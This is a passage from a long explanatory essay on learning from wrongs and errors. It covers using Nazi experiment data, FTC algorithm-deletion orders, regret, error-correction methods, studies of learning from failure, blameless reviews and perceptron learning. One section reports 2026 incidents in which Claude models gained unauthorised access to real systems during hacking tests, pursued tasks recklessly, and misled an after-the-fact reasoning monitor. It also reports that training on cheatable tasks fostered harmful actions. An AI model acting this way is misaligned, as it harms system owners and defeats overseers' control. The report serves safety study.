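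A defender of the argument could say that people are also complicit in a wrong if they later condone it or fail to denounce it. A researcher could then avoid complicity by denouncing the experiments wherever she cites them. Catholic moral theology recognises degrees of distance from a wrong. In 2020, the Vatican's doctrinal office accepted, when no other vaccine was available, Covid-19 vaccines whose makers had used cell lines derived from aborted foetuses, because it considered the patient's connection with the abortions remote. By this standard, a researcher who chooses to use the Dachau tables is closer to the crime than a sailor whom a rescue crew puts in a hot bath.

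Another argument against using the results is that it will encourage similar experiments. A researcher who knows that the world will accept his findings however he gets them has less reason to respect his subjects. This may be true, but the effect must outweigh the lives the results would save. Suppose that using them would save 10 people and that another such experiment would kill 80. If only the number of deaths matters, refusing is better only if using the results would raise the chance of another experiment by more than 12.5 percentage points. Citing the results in a medical journal would hardly influence a government at war that much. The German air force wanted the Dachau results for its own pilots and would have wanted them whatever American scientists did later.

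The argument is stronger when the same people will get more opportunities to do wrong. American courts often refuse to hear even reliable evidence from illegal police searches, mainly to discourage the police from making more of them. A hospital that employs ambitious researchers is in a similar position, but it can also dismiss them, report them to the police and refuse to let them publish. If those penalties are enough to deter them, the hospital doesn't also need to withhold the results from patients.

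Pozos rejects the data because he thinks using it is disrespectful. The experimenters valued prisoners only as bodies to measure, he argues, and anyone who uses the measurements as a scientific benchmark implies the same thing. The fact that good comes from a wrong is not enough to support his conclusion. The Conversation gives the example of murder victims who become organ donors, to which nobody objects. The comparison is imperfect, because donors or their families usually agree to the donation, whereas the prisoners agreed to nothing. This suggests that whether it is wrong to use the data depends largely on what the victims wanted or would have wanted. Pozos reports that relatives fear continued use would express support for Nazi ideas, while a small number of Dachau survivors think it permissible.

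It may also matter who did the research. Kirkwood, in *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, contrasts the Nazi experiments with the records Jewish doctors in the Warsaw Ghetto kept of starvation there. These doctors had not caused the starvation and were victims themselves. Kirkwood is not sure that their work was free of indignity to the people they observed, but he would allow its use more readily than the use of research by oppressors.

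According to the article in The Conversation, whether the data may be used depends on whether society has met its obligations to the victims, including recognizing the wrong, punishing those responsible and keeping an honest memory of what happened. If society has largely done so, it may be acceptable to use the data openly. The papers that cited Alexander's report without explanation do not meet this standard. Caplan also worries that tainted information becomes an ordinary part of medical knowledge and people stop noticing how it was obtained. Under the American Medical Association's code, as Kirkwood describes it, researchers should disclose that the data do not meet ethical standards, describe what was wrong with the experiments, give a compelling reason for using the results, such as saving lives when no other relevant data exist, and show respect for the victims.

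The argument from unjust benefit can apply even to people who are neither complicit nor disrespectful. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who benefit from an injustice they did not commit can owe something to its victims. He thought that someone who sincerely condemns the injustice should not be content to keep what she gained from it while the victims go uncompensated. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), also considered people who had no part in the wrong. They found the case fairly straightforward if such a person can return what she received to its rightful owner. It is harder to say what she should do if she can't.

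Knowledge is one of the hard cases for this argument. If a woman inherits a stolen painting, keeping it deprives the owner of it, and returning it gives it back to him. The prisoners at Dachau never had the knowledge that the doctors gained by killing them, and a surgeon who stops using the cooling curves from those experiments restores nothing to them. The argument therefore seems to support compensating survivors and families, or giving up money earned from the results, more than it supports refusing to use the results.

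### Reasons to keep them

It is also harder to refuse knowledge than money. A doctor who has read that hot baths revive people cannot decide not to know it. She could ignore it when choosing a treatment, as jurors try to ignore a remark that a judge tells them to disregard, but a fisherman pulled from the sea might then die because he wasn't given a bath. He did nothing to the prisoners, and there is no obvious reason why honouring them should put his life at risk.

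Caplan once defended using the Dachau data when there is no other way to save a life or prevent disability or intense suffering. He rejected appeals to national security, which the doctors at Nuremberg also made. On this view, refusing to use the data needs a justification if someone will die as a result. A critic could reply that a decent person will not use certain ways of saving lives, and killing people to learn from them is certainly one of these. But a person who uses old results does not kill anybody, so the critic needs to show what is wrong with the use itself. The strongest objections are that it disrespects the victims and that it may encourage similar harms. Openness about where the results came from does much to answer the first objection, and the risk of encouragement varies from case to case.

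The argument from need is weaker when other sources exist, as they usually do. Kirkwood thinks Nazi research now has minimal value because far more reliable data are available. If researchers can learn the same thing from volunteers in six months, and nobody will die in the meantime, they lose little by waiting and avoid offending the victims' families. The reason to use the old results is much stronger in very urgent or rare cases, such as an accidental release of phosgene.

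### When the learner did the harm

The doctor who never opened the kidney test results did the harm herself, so she cannot become complicit in it by using what she learned. Whether using it would encourage wrongdoing depends on why she acted as she did. If she was careless, she learned by accident, and letting her apply the lesson gives nobody a reason to be careless. If she deliberately gave a high dose to see what would happen, letting her use the result gives her what she harmed the patient to get. Her patient is alive, so the hospital can ask him how he feels about others learning from his case. He may well want them to, though he might object to seeing his scans in a lecture.

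The injured man would have more reason to object if the doctor profited. Suppose she writes up the case and wins a promotion, and the hospital develops an automatic kidney warning and sells it. Future patients need doctors to learn to check kidney tests, but they don't need her promotion or the hospital's income. The hospital could publish the warning without giving her credit, let other hospitals have the software free, and pay for the injured man's care. Kirkwood notes that an organisation's apology seems less sincere if the organisation still benefits from its wrongdoing, and that patents may make such benefits last. If the hospital knows something its competitors don't, it can also give up that advantage by telling them, which helps more patients.

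The knowledge gained from a harm is sometimes hard to separate from the rewards it brings. If injuring a man made a doctor better at her work, she may earn more for the rest of her career, and she can't give up the skill without harming patients. She could still pay him part of what she earns. Withholding credit for a harmful experiment can also conflict with honesty, since readers may need to know who carried it out to judge whether to trust it. A journal can name the experimenters without listing the work among their achievements.

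Is she merely permitted to learn from what she did, or does she have a duty to? There is a simple argument that she has a duty:

1. She owes each patient reasonable care.
2. Reasonable care includes guarding against a serious danger she knows about, if she can do so at little cost.
3. She now knows that she sometimes skips kidney tests and that this can nearly kill someone.
4. So she owes her next patient some precaution against skipping the test.

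By this argument, a colleague who learned from the same case that he skips tests would have the same duty, even though he did not cause the injury. But she has a further reason, because an apology to the injured man means little if she goes on practising as before. Similarly, under international law, a state responsible for a wrong may have to give assurances that it will not happen again.

One objection is that a duty to learn can make the victim a means to the wrongdoer's improvement. If the wrongdoer tells the victim how much his injury has taught her, he may reasonably feel that she is thinking about herself. He may prefer compensation, or never to see her again. The objection is a good reason not to treat her learning as settling what she owes him, and not to expect him to find comfort in it, but it does not justify leaving the next patient in danger.

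Another objection is that a doctor may learn the wrong lesson from a single injury, since fear may keep her from responding to the evidence as correctly as Good's theorem assumes. So the duty is better understood as a duty to investigate and then do what the findings support, which may be nothing. She can also satisfy the argument by giving up prescribing, since she would then have no next patient to protect. However strong the duty is, it applies only after the harm has happened, so it could not have justified hurting the man in order to learn from it.

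### Deleting what a company has learned

The legal remedy closest to rejecting tainted knowledge is *algorithmic disgorgement*. Disgorgement means giving up the gains of wrongdoing, which in this case are models a company trained on data it had no right to use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has included this remedy in several orders.

According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In January 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and had developed facial recognition using its customers' pictures. The settlement gave Everalbum ninety days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with illegally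 collected data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is partly a product of its training data, so if the company deleted only the photos, it would keep much of what it had gained from them.

A 2022 settlement applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected data from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial-recognition models and the images used to develop them, for somewhat different reasons. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters, so using the models could have caused more of the same harm. The objection to keeping Everalbum's model, by contrast, would have applied even if the model had been perfectly accurate.

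Deleting a model takes back only part of an unjust benefit. When Everalbum deleted its models, its customers received no payment. Its engineers presumably still remembered which methods had worked, and any customers or investors the models had attracted did not have to leave. But deletion does remove one reason to take data without permission. Because companies collect data continually, the argument that keeping the benefit encourages more harm is stronger here than it was for Dachau.

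Deletion can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a company trains a model on hospital scans without permission, and the model finds tumours that doctors miss. If the FTC orders its immediate deletion, some patients will die of tumours it would have found. The agency could let hospitals keep using it while the company pays the patients whose scans it took, forfeits its profits and trains a replacement on scans it may lawfully use. But if the agency always spares useful models, companies will have a reason to take data without permission and make themselves indispensable. A deadline for replacing the model would protect patients without letting the company keep it indefinitely. Removing only part of what a model has learned might also be possible, though it is technically difficult.

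Algorithm disgorgement has lost support at the FTC. IAPP's *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy* quotes Ben Wiseman, then a senior privacy official at the agency, calling it a "significant part" of that strategy. But in March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that he did not rule out any option but wanted a remedy to solve the problem at hand.

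On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial-recognition models. OkCupid and its owner agreed not to misrepresent their privacy policies. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted 3 million photos. It also told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticised the settlement, that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. The deletion came twelve years after the transfer, when Clarifai had probably already gained most of the advantage it would get from the photos.

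In December 2025, the FTC also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI company, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the case was about a tool that could write fake customer reviews, so it gives little evidence of how the FTC will treat improperly obtained data. The agency still orders companies to delete data in some cases. In June 2026, after a breach exposed the records of more than 10 million students, it ordered an education company to delete information it did not need, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). The FTC can still order a company to delete a model trained on improperly obtained data, but companies now have less reason to expect that it will.

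### Being glad of the lesson

Suppose the doctor does everything she should. Ten years later she is unusually careful and has trained dozens of others to be careful, and several people are alive as a result. Is it wrong for her to be glad of what happened?

Williams, who introduced agent-regret with the lorry driver, also discussed a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint. If he becomes a great painter, Williams thought, he may still regret what he did to them, but he judges his choice from within a life that his success has made worthwhile. He can't wholeheartedly wish he had stayed at home. The doctor, unlike the painter, did not gamble on becoming better at her work. But she too looks back from a life that the harm has shaped, and her regret may be less simple as a result.

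In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argued that people who affirm something unconditionally are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it. In an example he took from Derek Parfit, a girl of 14 decides to have a child, though she should have waited until she could give a child a better start. Later she loves her son. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so she cannot wish on balance that she had waited without wishing that he did not exist. She can admit that the decision was wrong and still take the reasons against it seriously, but she can no longer wholly regret it. Wallace thought that many people are in a similar position without realising it, because the lives they value depend on past and present injustice.

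If the doctor affirms her present life in this way, she seems committed to being glad of the man's injury, which would be terrible. But a lesson, unlike a child, can usually be gained another way. She could have become careful by reading about someone else's mistake, or by skipping a test and realizing it before the patient took the drug. So she can value her carefulness and still wish without reservation that she had never hurt him. The same applies to hot baths for victims of cold water, which doctors could have learned to use from animal experiments. Wallace's problem returns if she later marries a lawyer she met at the inquiry and they have a daughter, because she would not have had that child if the man had not been injured.

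In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman considered people who use such feelings to decide what to do. She discussed parents who could have their baby's deafness cured. If they leave him deaf, they will come to love the person he grows up to be, and will be glad that they did not change him. Harman argued that their gladness would be reasonable, because they would be attached to him, but would not show that they had been right to leave him deaf. If they had cured him, they would have been just as glad that they did.

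She thought that future gladness can sometimes be a guide. Someone who expects to be glad that she went to the dentist usually has good reason to go, because she will be glad for the same reasons that make going sensible now. But a doctor who wants to give a patient a dangerous dose to find out what it does can't justify it by predicting that she will be glad to know. Her prediction may be right, but the patient has not agreed to the risk.

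## Reflective error correction in people and organisations

Suppose the doctor accepts that she was careless and wants to learn from it. She still has to work out what to change. *Reflective error correction* means finding the cause of a mistake by examining one's own reasoning, changing the policy and testing the change. It has five steps:

1. Detect the mistake.
2. Find its cause.
3. Decide how widely the lesson applies.
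4. Change the policy.
5. Test the change.

### How each step can fail

Mistakes that do no harm are easy to miss, and the doctor could miss even a harmful one if the man went to another hospital and nobody told her. To find the harmless ones, somebody has to look at how she makes decisions, for example by checking the computer log for a random sample of her prescriptions.

Suppose she detects the mistake and blames tiredness because she remembers being tired. If the log shows that she skips tests just as often when she is rested, tiredness isn't the cause. The cause may be that the prescribing screen doesn't show kidney results and she has come to assume that the pharmacist checks them.

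She draws the lesson too narrowly if she now checks kidney function before prescribing this blood thinner, but not before prescribing an antibiotic that the kidneys also clear. Refusing to prescribe anything without a full set of blood tests would be too broad a response, since some patients may have strokes while they wait. How broadly the lesson should apply depends on what caused the mistake. If the screen caused it, the lesson covers every drug whose dose depends on a test result, and every doctor who uses the screen. If an emergency next door called her away, the lesson may be only about what to do after an interruption.

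She may also draw the right lesson and fail to change her policy. A resolution to be more careful, like the gambler's resolution, may not last. The hospital could change the software so that nobody can sign a prescription without opening the test result, though some doctors will learn to open it and click past without reading it.

Finally, she may test the change badly. Suppose skipped tests used to cause one bleed in every 1,000 prescriptions. If she writes 500 more and nobody bleeds, she has learned very little, because there was a 61% chance of that even if nothing had changed. She would learn much more by counting the tests she opens. If she used to skip one in ten and hasn't changed, the chance that she opens 50 in a row is about one in 200.

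### Popper, Rawls and Argyris

Karl Popper thought that scientific knowledge grows as scientists eliminate errors. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he summarised the process as P₁ → TT → EE → P₂. Scientists start with a problem, propose a tentative theory, try to eliminate its errors by testing and criticising it, and arrive at a new problem. Popper thought that no number of successes could prove a theory, and that scientists should therefore look for the tests it is most likely to fail.

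A failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. They kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they looked for another planet, but there wasn't one, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory. Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory in this way if the rescue led to new predictions that might fail. By this standard, a doctor who skips a test and blames the noisy ward should predict that she skips fewer tests on quiet days, and then check.

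A policy can be worth keeping even though it sometimes fails. If doctors already expected a dosing rule to harm 2% of patients, one bleed doesn't refute it. To judge the rule, they have to compare its rate of harm with that of other rules.

Moral mistakes are harder to detect, because there may be no failed prediction to reveal them. John Rawls described a method for finding them in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases, and when the two conflict they revise whichever seems less secure. They continue until the principles and judgments fit together, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose the doctor believes that patients should make their own decisions about treatment, but also that she was right not to worry this man by mentioning the risk of bleeding. If he tells her he would have refused the drug had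 he known, she has to give up one belief or explain why his case is an exception.

Rawls wanted people to leave out judgments made when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. But people can still reach a reflective equilibrium that is badly wrong. A slaveholder whose principles and judgments share a prejudice may find no conflict to resolve. Defenders of the method reply that people should also consider rival moral theories and what is known about psychology and history. This makes it harder for a prejudice to survive, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it.

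The management theorist Chris Argyris was interested in how far back an organisation looks for a cause. He compared ordinary correction, which he called *single-loop learning*, to a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68°F. In *double-loop learning*, someone also asks whether 68°F is the right setting. After the bleed, a hospital engages in single-loop learning if it reminds its doctors to check kidney tests, and in double-loop learning if it also asks whether it should judge doctors by how many patients they see per shift. Argyris thought that organisations often avoid such questions because the answers would embarrass the people in charge. But double-loop learning is not always better, since the hospital need not reconsider its aims if the doctor simply typed a wrong digit.

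### Whether people learn more from failure

*Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants, in which people learned less from failure than from success, contrary to a common belief. The researchers asked questions with two possible answers, told participants they had answered correctly or incorrectly, and tested them later. Either kind of feedback revealed the right answer. Yet telemarketers told they were right got 62% of the later questions correct, against 48% for those told they were wrong, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where the researchers worked. When participants guessed the meaning of symbols in an invented script, the scores were 80% and 59%.

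The researchers argue that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. Participants who failed remembered fewer of the answers they had chosen. They also learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes.

In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) repeated the symbol task in two experiments with 520 people. Under the original conditions, people later scored 88% after success and 52% after failure, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers kept the payments the same but described each wrong answer as losing money, the scores were 79% and 70%, too close for the researchers to be confident of any difference. Telling people the right answer also narrowed the gap, to 85% against 75%. In neither case did people learn more from failure than from success.

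*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more experiments, with 1,306 participants. People again did worse after failure, whether the feedback was about "your answer" or "the answer", and whether they expected the task to be easy or hard. But when the task followed a rule and the researchers briefly explained it after the feedback, the disadvantage disappeared. In some conditions, people who had failed learned new material better.

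These replications may all share a flaw. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that people who learn nothing from the feedback may still give a second answer consistent with their first. In the symbol task, the researchers count a consistent answer as correct if the person was told "correct" the first time, and as wrong if the person was told "incorrect". Let L be the share of answers people learn, and c the chance that they answer consistently when they haven't learned. Their expected scores are then:

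After success: L + (1 − L) × c

After failure: L + (1 − L) × (1 − c)

If L is 0.40 and c is 0.80 in both groups, the scores are 88% and 52%, as in the replication by Keith and colleagues, even though both groups learned equally well. This doesn't prove that consistency explains the result, because suitable values of L and c would fit many pairs of scores. But the commentary also describes an experiment that produced the same gap without any feedback. *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”* accepts that consistency matters in some tasks but denies that it explains the original results. It argues that this explanation would require people to think they should stick to their first intuition even after learning something new. So how much worse people learn from failure is uncertain, but the experiments give little support to the popular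 view that they learn better from it.

The symbol task also involves guessing, and people who guess wrongly about an invented script can't feel that they should have known better. Confident errors may be different. In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found that people who hear the right answer to a general-knowledge question are more likely to correct an error if they had been sure of it. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. One explanation is that people pay more attention when they are surprised. In a later study, the effect lasted a week, but when people forgot the right answer, the errors they had been sure of were the most likely to return. So a doctor who was sure that a dose was safe may remember the correction well at first but still benefit from a reminder later.

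People can also learn by deliberately practising where their errors do little harm. In *error management training*, learners explore a task such as using new software with little guidance, and their instructors tell them that errors help them learn. A 2008 meta-analysis by Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies comparing this with other training, such as following step-by-step instructions. Learners who received error management training did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and by 0.80 on tasks that differed in structure from those they had practised. This suggests that doctors should make many of their mistakes on simulators, where they can't harm patients.

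Even a person who attends to a failure may not know what to do instead. Edward Thorndike observed in 1931 that hearing "right" strengthens a response much more than hearing "wrong" weakens one. When there are many options, a failure rules out only one, while a success identifies one that works. Onlookers seem to overlook such difficulties. *Success follows failure less often than expected, study finds* (2024) describes 11 experiments, with more than 1,800 participants, in which people expected success to follow failure much more often than it does. For instance, they greatly overestimated how many nurses, lawyers and teachers pass their licensing exams after failing them. A hospital may be making the same error if it assumes that a terrible experience has taught a doctor her lesson.

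### Rockets and surgeons

An organisation can investigate a failure even if the person who caused it would rather forget it. *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. It reported that they learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned.

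KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, found a different pattern among individuals. They followed 71 heart surgeons for ten years as the surgeons took up a new, less invasive technique, and counted a procedure as a failure if the patient died. Over more than 6,500 procedures, surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but more after colleagues' failures than after colleagues' successes. They also learned more from their own failures if they had more past successes, or if their colleagues had failed more.

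The results fit the researchers' suggestion that people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. But a patient can die without anyone having made a mistake, so a surgeon who blames the patient's condition may be right and have nothing to correct.

The statistics in both studies may be misleading. Researchers often estimate learning by relating the chance of failure on each attempt to the numbers of earlier successes and failures. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested this method on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so no learning occurred. In one example, the method still implied that each past failure lowered the risk of another by about 3 percentage points. Results were statistically significant closer to half the time than the expected 5%.

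Part of the problem is that the number of past successes rises between failures, while the number of past failures stays the same. Each failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that run. This makes past successes look dangerous under the method, which can in turn make past failures look beneficial.

Bennett and Snyder list the rocket study and the surgeon study among those that used this approach, but they reanalysed neither. The error could easily have exaggerated how much rocket makers learned from failure. It is less obvious how it would make surgeons seem to learn more from their own successes, since in its simple form it has the opposite effect. When Bennett and Snyder examined how the result of one liver transplant affected the next few, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some of their analyses a failure made another failure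 more likely.

Strategy Science (2026), which published the criticism, gave it that year's best-paper award. The award committee thought that close studies of a few organisations are more informative than these large statistical ones unless researchers fix the problem. The findings of close studies are generally pessimistic. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, for example, studied nurses' daily work and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems and errors their staff encountered. This suggests that organisations seldom learn from failure without a deliberate effort, though it doesn't show that they are incapable of learning from it.

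### Reviews without blame

One obstacle is that people hide their mistakes. Edmondson asked executives what share of the failures in their organisations were blameworthy, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share their organisations treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. These are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, employees have good reason to hide their mistakes.

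A *blameless review* tries to remove that reason. The people involved in an incident describe what they saw, what they expected and why their actions made sense to them at the time, and the organisation promises not to punish them for an honest account. Together they write a timeline, look for conditions that would have led other people to make the same mistake, and assign someone to change each one. Software companies use such reviews after their systems fail. Similarly, in aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from American pilots, and the regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation.

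A hospital that adopts these reviews may record more errors than before. In an early study, Edmondson found that better-led hospital units reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. So a rising count can be a good sign, and to know whether patients are safer, a hospital needs a measure that doesn't depend on staff reporting their own errors.

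Critics object that blameless reviews leave no one responsible. Nearly every act has causes outside the person, so a review that looks only for such causes will almost always find some. The patient may ask why the doctor didn't read his test and be told only about the layout of a screen. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors who work on patient safety, argued in 2009 that some failures call for penalties. Their main example was hospital staff who repeatedly fail to clean their hands, even after the hospital has made it easy and explained why it matters.

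Defenders reply that people can be responsible without being punished. The doctor still has to tell the truth about what she did, apologise to the man and help prevent a repetition. The hospital can also exclude conduct such as deliberate harm or working drunk from its promise and handle it in a separate inquiry. This seems a good answer for ordinary slips, which punishment does little to prevent. It works less well in doubtful cases, because a doctor who doesn't know whether the hospital will call her conduct a slip or recklessness still has a reason to say little.

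A review can also go wrong if the reviewers are too polite to examine motives. If the doctor skipped the test because she wanted to get home, her wish to leave is one of the causes, and a better screen may not change it. Reviewers can ask about her reasons without deciding what she deserves.

### Anthropic's changes after the 2026 incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside company had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described what the company had changed.

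The office of Greg Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office also pointed out that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. After finding it in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

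Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In a September follow-up, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more readily but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly. The incidents would not have happened without the configuration error, but it did not fully explain them.

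Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that flawed training tasks, which models could complete by cheating, contributed to the incidents. When researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, it became willing to take harmful actions in simulations. The experiment shows that such training can produce similar behaviour, but does not establish that it did so in these incidents.

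Most of the changes in the August post concern the conditions under which Anthropic tests and trains its models. The company had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, and it added others:

- It paused its cyber evaluations and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.
- It moved high-risk internal tests to more strongly isolated systems.
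- It asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to keep tests offline by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that each task is solvable.
- It asked them to state the limits of a task as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that might be false.
- It paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and added a similar monitor to them. Some remained paused at the end of August.

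Anthropic applied the lesson beyond the company whose tests had gone wrong, to its own evaluations and to other partners that test models with reduced safeguards. It did not extend the testing rules to customers using models with the normal safeguards. Earlier, in April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and moved roughly 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but by its own account the security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. As in a blameless review, it did not name the reviewers, and it said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

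Tests of these changes have given mixed results. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

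Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that made the mistakes. It may repeat an error when it reviews its own work, as it did in July when it accepted the models' own explanation. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and employees.

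## How learning algorithms turn errors into changes of policy

A computer program can correct its errors without examining its reasoning. A *learning algorithm* is a procedure for adjusting a program in response to data, and many apply the same formula after every error. The formula determines in advance what an error is evidence of. Some algorithms treat each error as evidence against the program's way of deciding, while others treat it as evidence against an adviser or a hypothesis about the world.

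Computer scientists call any wrong prediction a mistake, even if nothing in the data could have prevented it. In their sense, the doctor whose patient had an undetectable sensitivity made a mistake too. *Error* is a better word for this wider class.

### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, sorts cases into two classes. It multiplies each measurement of a case by a number called a *weight*, adds the results, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. It changes its weights only when it puts a case in the wrong class.

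Suppose a perceptron has to choose between a full dose (+1) and a reduced dose (−1) of a drug. It has two measurements for each patient: how much better than average his kidneys are, and how much older than average he is. Let w be the list of weights, x the patient's measurements and y the right answer. After an error, the new weights are:

w_new = w_old + y × x

Both weights start at 0, and three patients arrive.

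1. The first patient's measurements are (2, 1), and he can take the full dose. The total is 0, which counts as an error, so the weights become (2, 1).
2. The second patient's are (1, 2), and he needs the reduced dose. The total is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so the perceptron wrongly chooses the full dose. It subtracts his measurements, and the weights become (1, −1).
3. The third patient's are (1, −1), and he can take the full dose. The total is 2, which is right, so nothing changes.

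Good kidneys now count in favour of the full dose and age counts against it, and the weights give the right dose for all three patients.

In 1962, Albert Novikoff proved a limit on how many errors a perceptron can make if some set of weights classifies every case correctly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives this limit as (R/γ)². R is the size of the largest case, which is the square root of the sum of its squared measurements. The *margin*, γ, is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest case. For these three patients, R² is 5 and the best boundary has a γ² of 0.5, so the perceptron can make at most ten errors, no matter how often or in what order it processes them.

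The proof in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) compares how far the weights move in one direction with how long they become. Let w* be a perfect set of weights, scaled to length 1. Each correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of w*, so after T errors it has moved at least Tγ. Each correction also adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because after an error the correction never points even partly in the direction of the old weights. After T errors, w is therefore at most R√T long. It can't have moved further in one direction than its whole length, so Tγ ≤ R√T, which gives T ≤ (R/γ)². This limit doesn't depend on the number of measurements, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, so a perceptron with a thousand measurements per patient has the same limit if R and γ are the same.

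Now suppose a fourth patient has the same measurements as the first but needs the reduced dose because of a rare sensitivity. No set of weights can produce the right dose for both. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) gives a version of the limit that allows for such cases, and if this patient appears once, the limit rises from 10 errors to 26. The perceptron corrects its weights for him as it would for anyone else. They become (−1, −2), and the first patient now gets the wrong dose. A doctor who halves every dose after seeing one rare sensitivity makes a similar error, but she could ask whether the case was unusual, while the perceptron's formula includes no such check.

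### Weighted majority

A program can also learn whom to trust. Suppose it must answer a series of yes-or-no questions using the advice of people or other programs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) begins with a strict rule, which is to ignore an adviser permanently after one error and follow the majority of the rest. If one adviser is perfect, a program with 1,024 advisers can err at most ten times, because each of its errors eliminates at least half of the remaining advisers. But if every adviser eventually errs, the program will have none left to follow.

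Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's *weighted majority algorithm* penalizes mistakes less severely. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. The program follows the side with more total weight, then halves the weight of each adviser who was wrong. If three of five advisers recommend the full dose and are wrong, their combined weight falls from 3 to 1.5. The other two still have a combined weight of 2, so they will win the next vote if the same groups disagree.

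The total weight starts at N. When the program errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. After M errors by the program, the total is at most N × (3/4)^M. If the best adviser has made m errors, her weight is (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives:

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂N)

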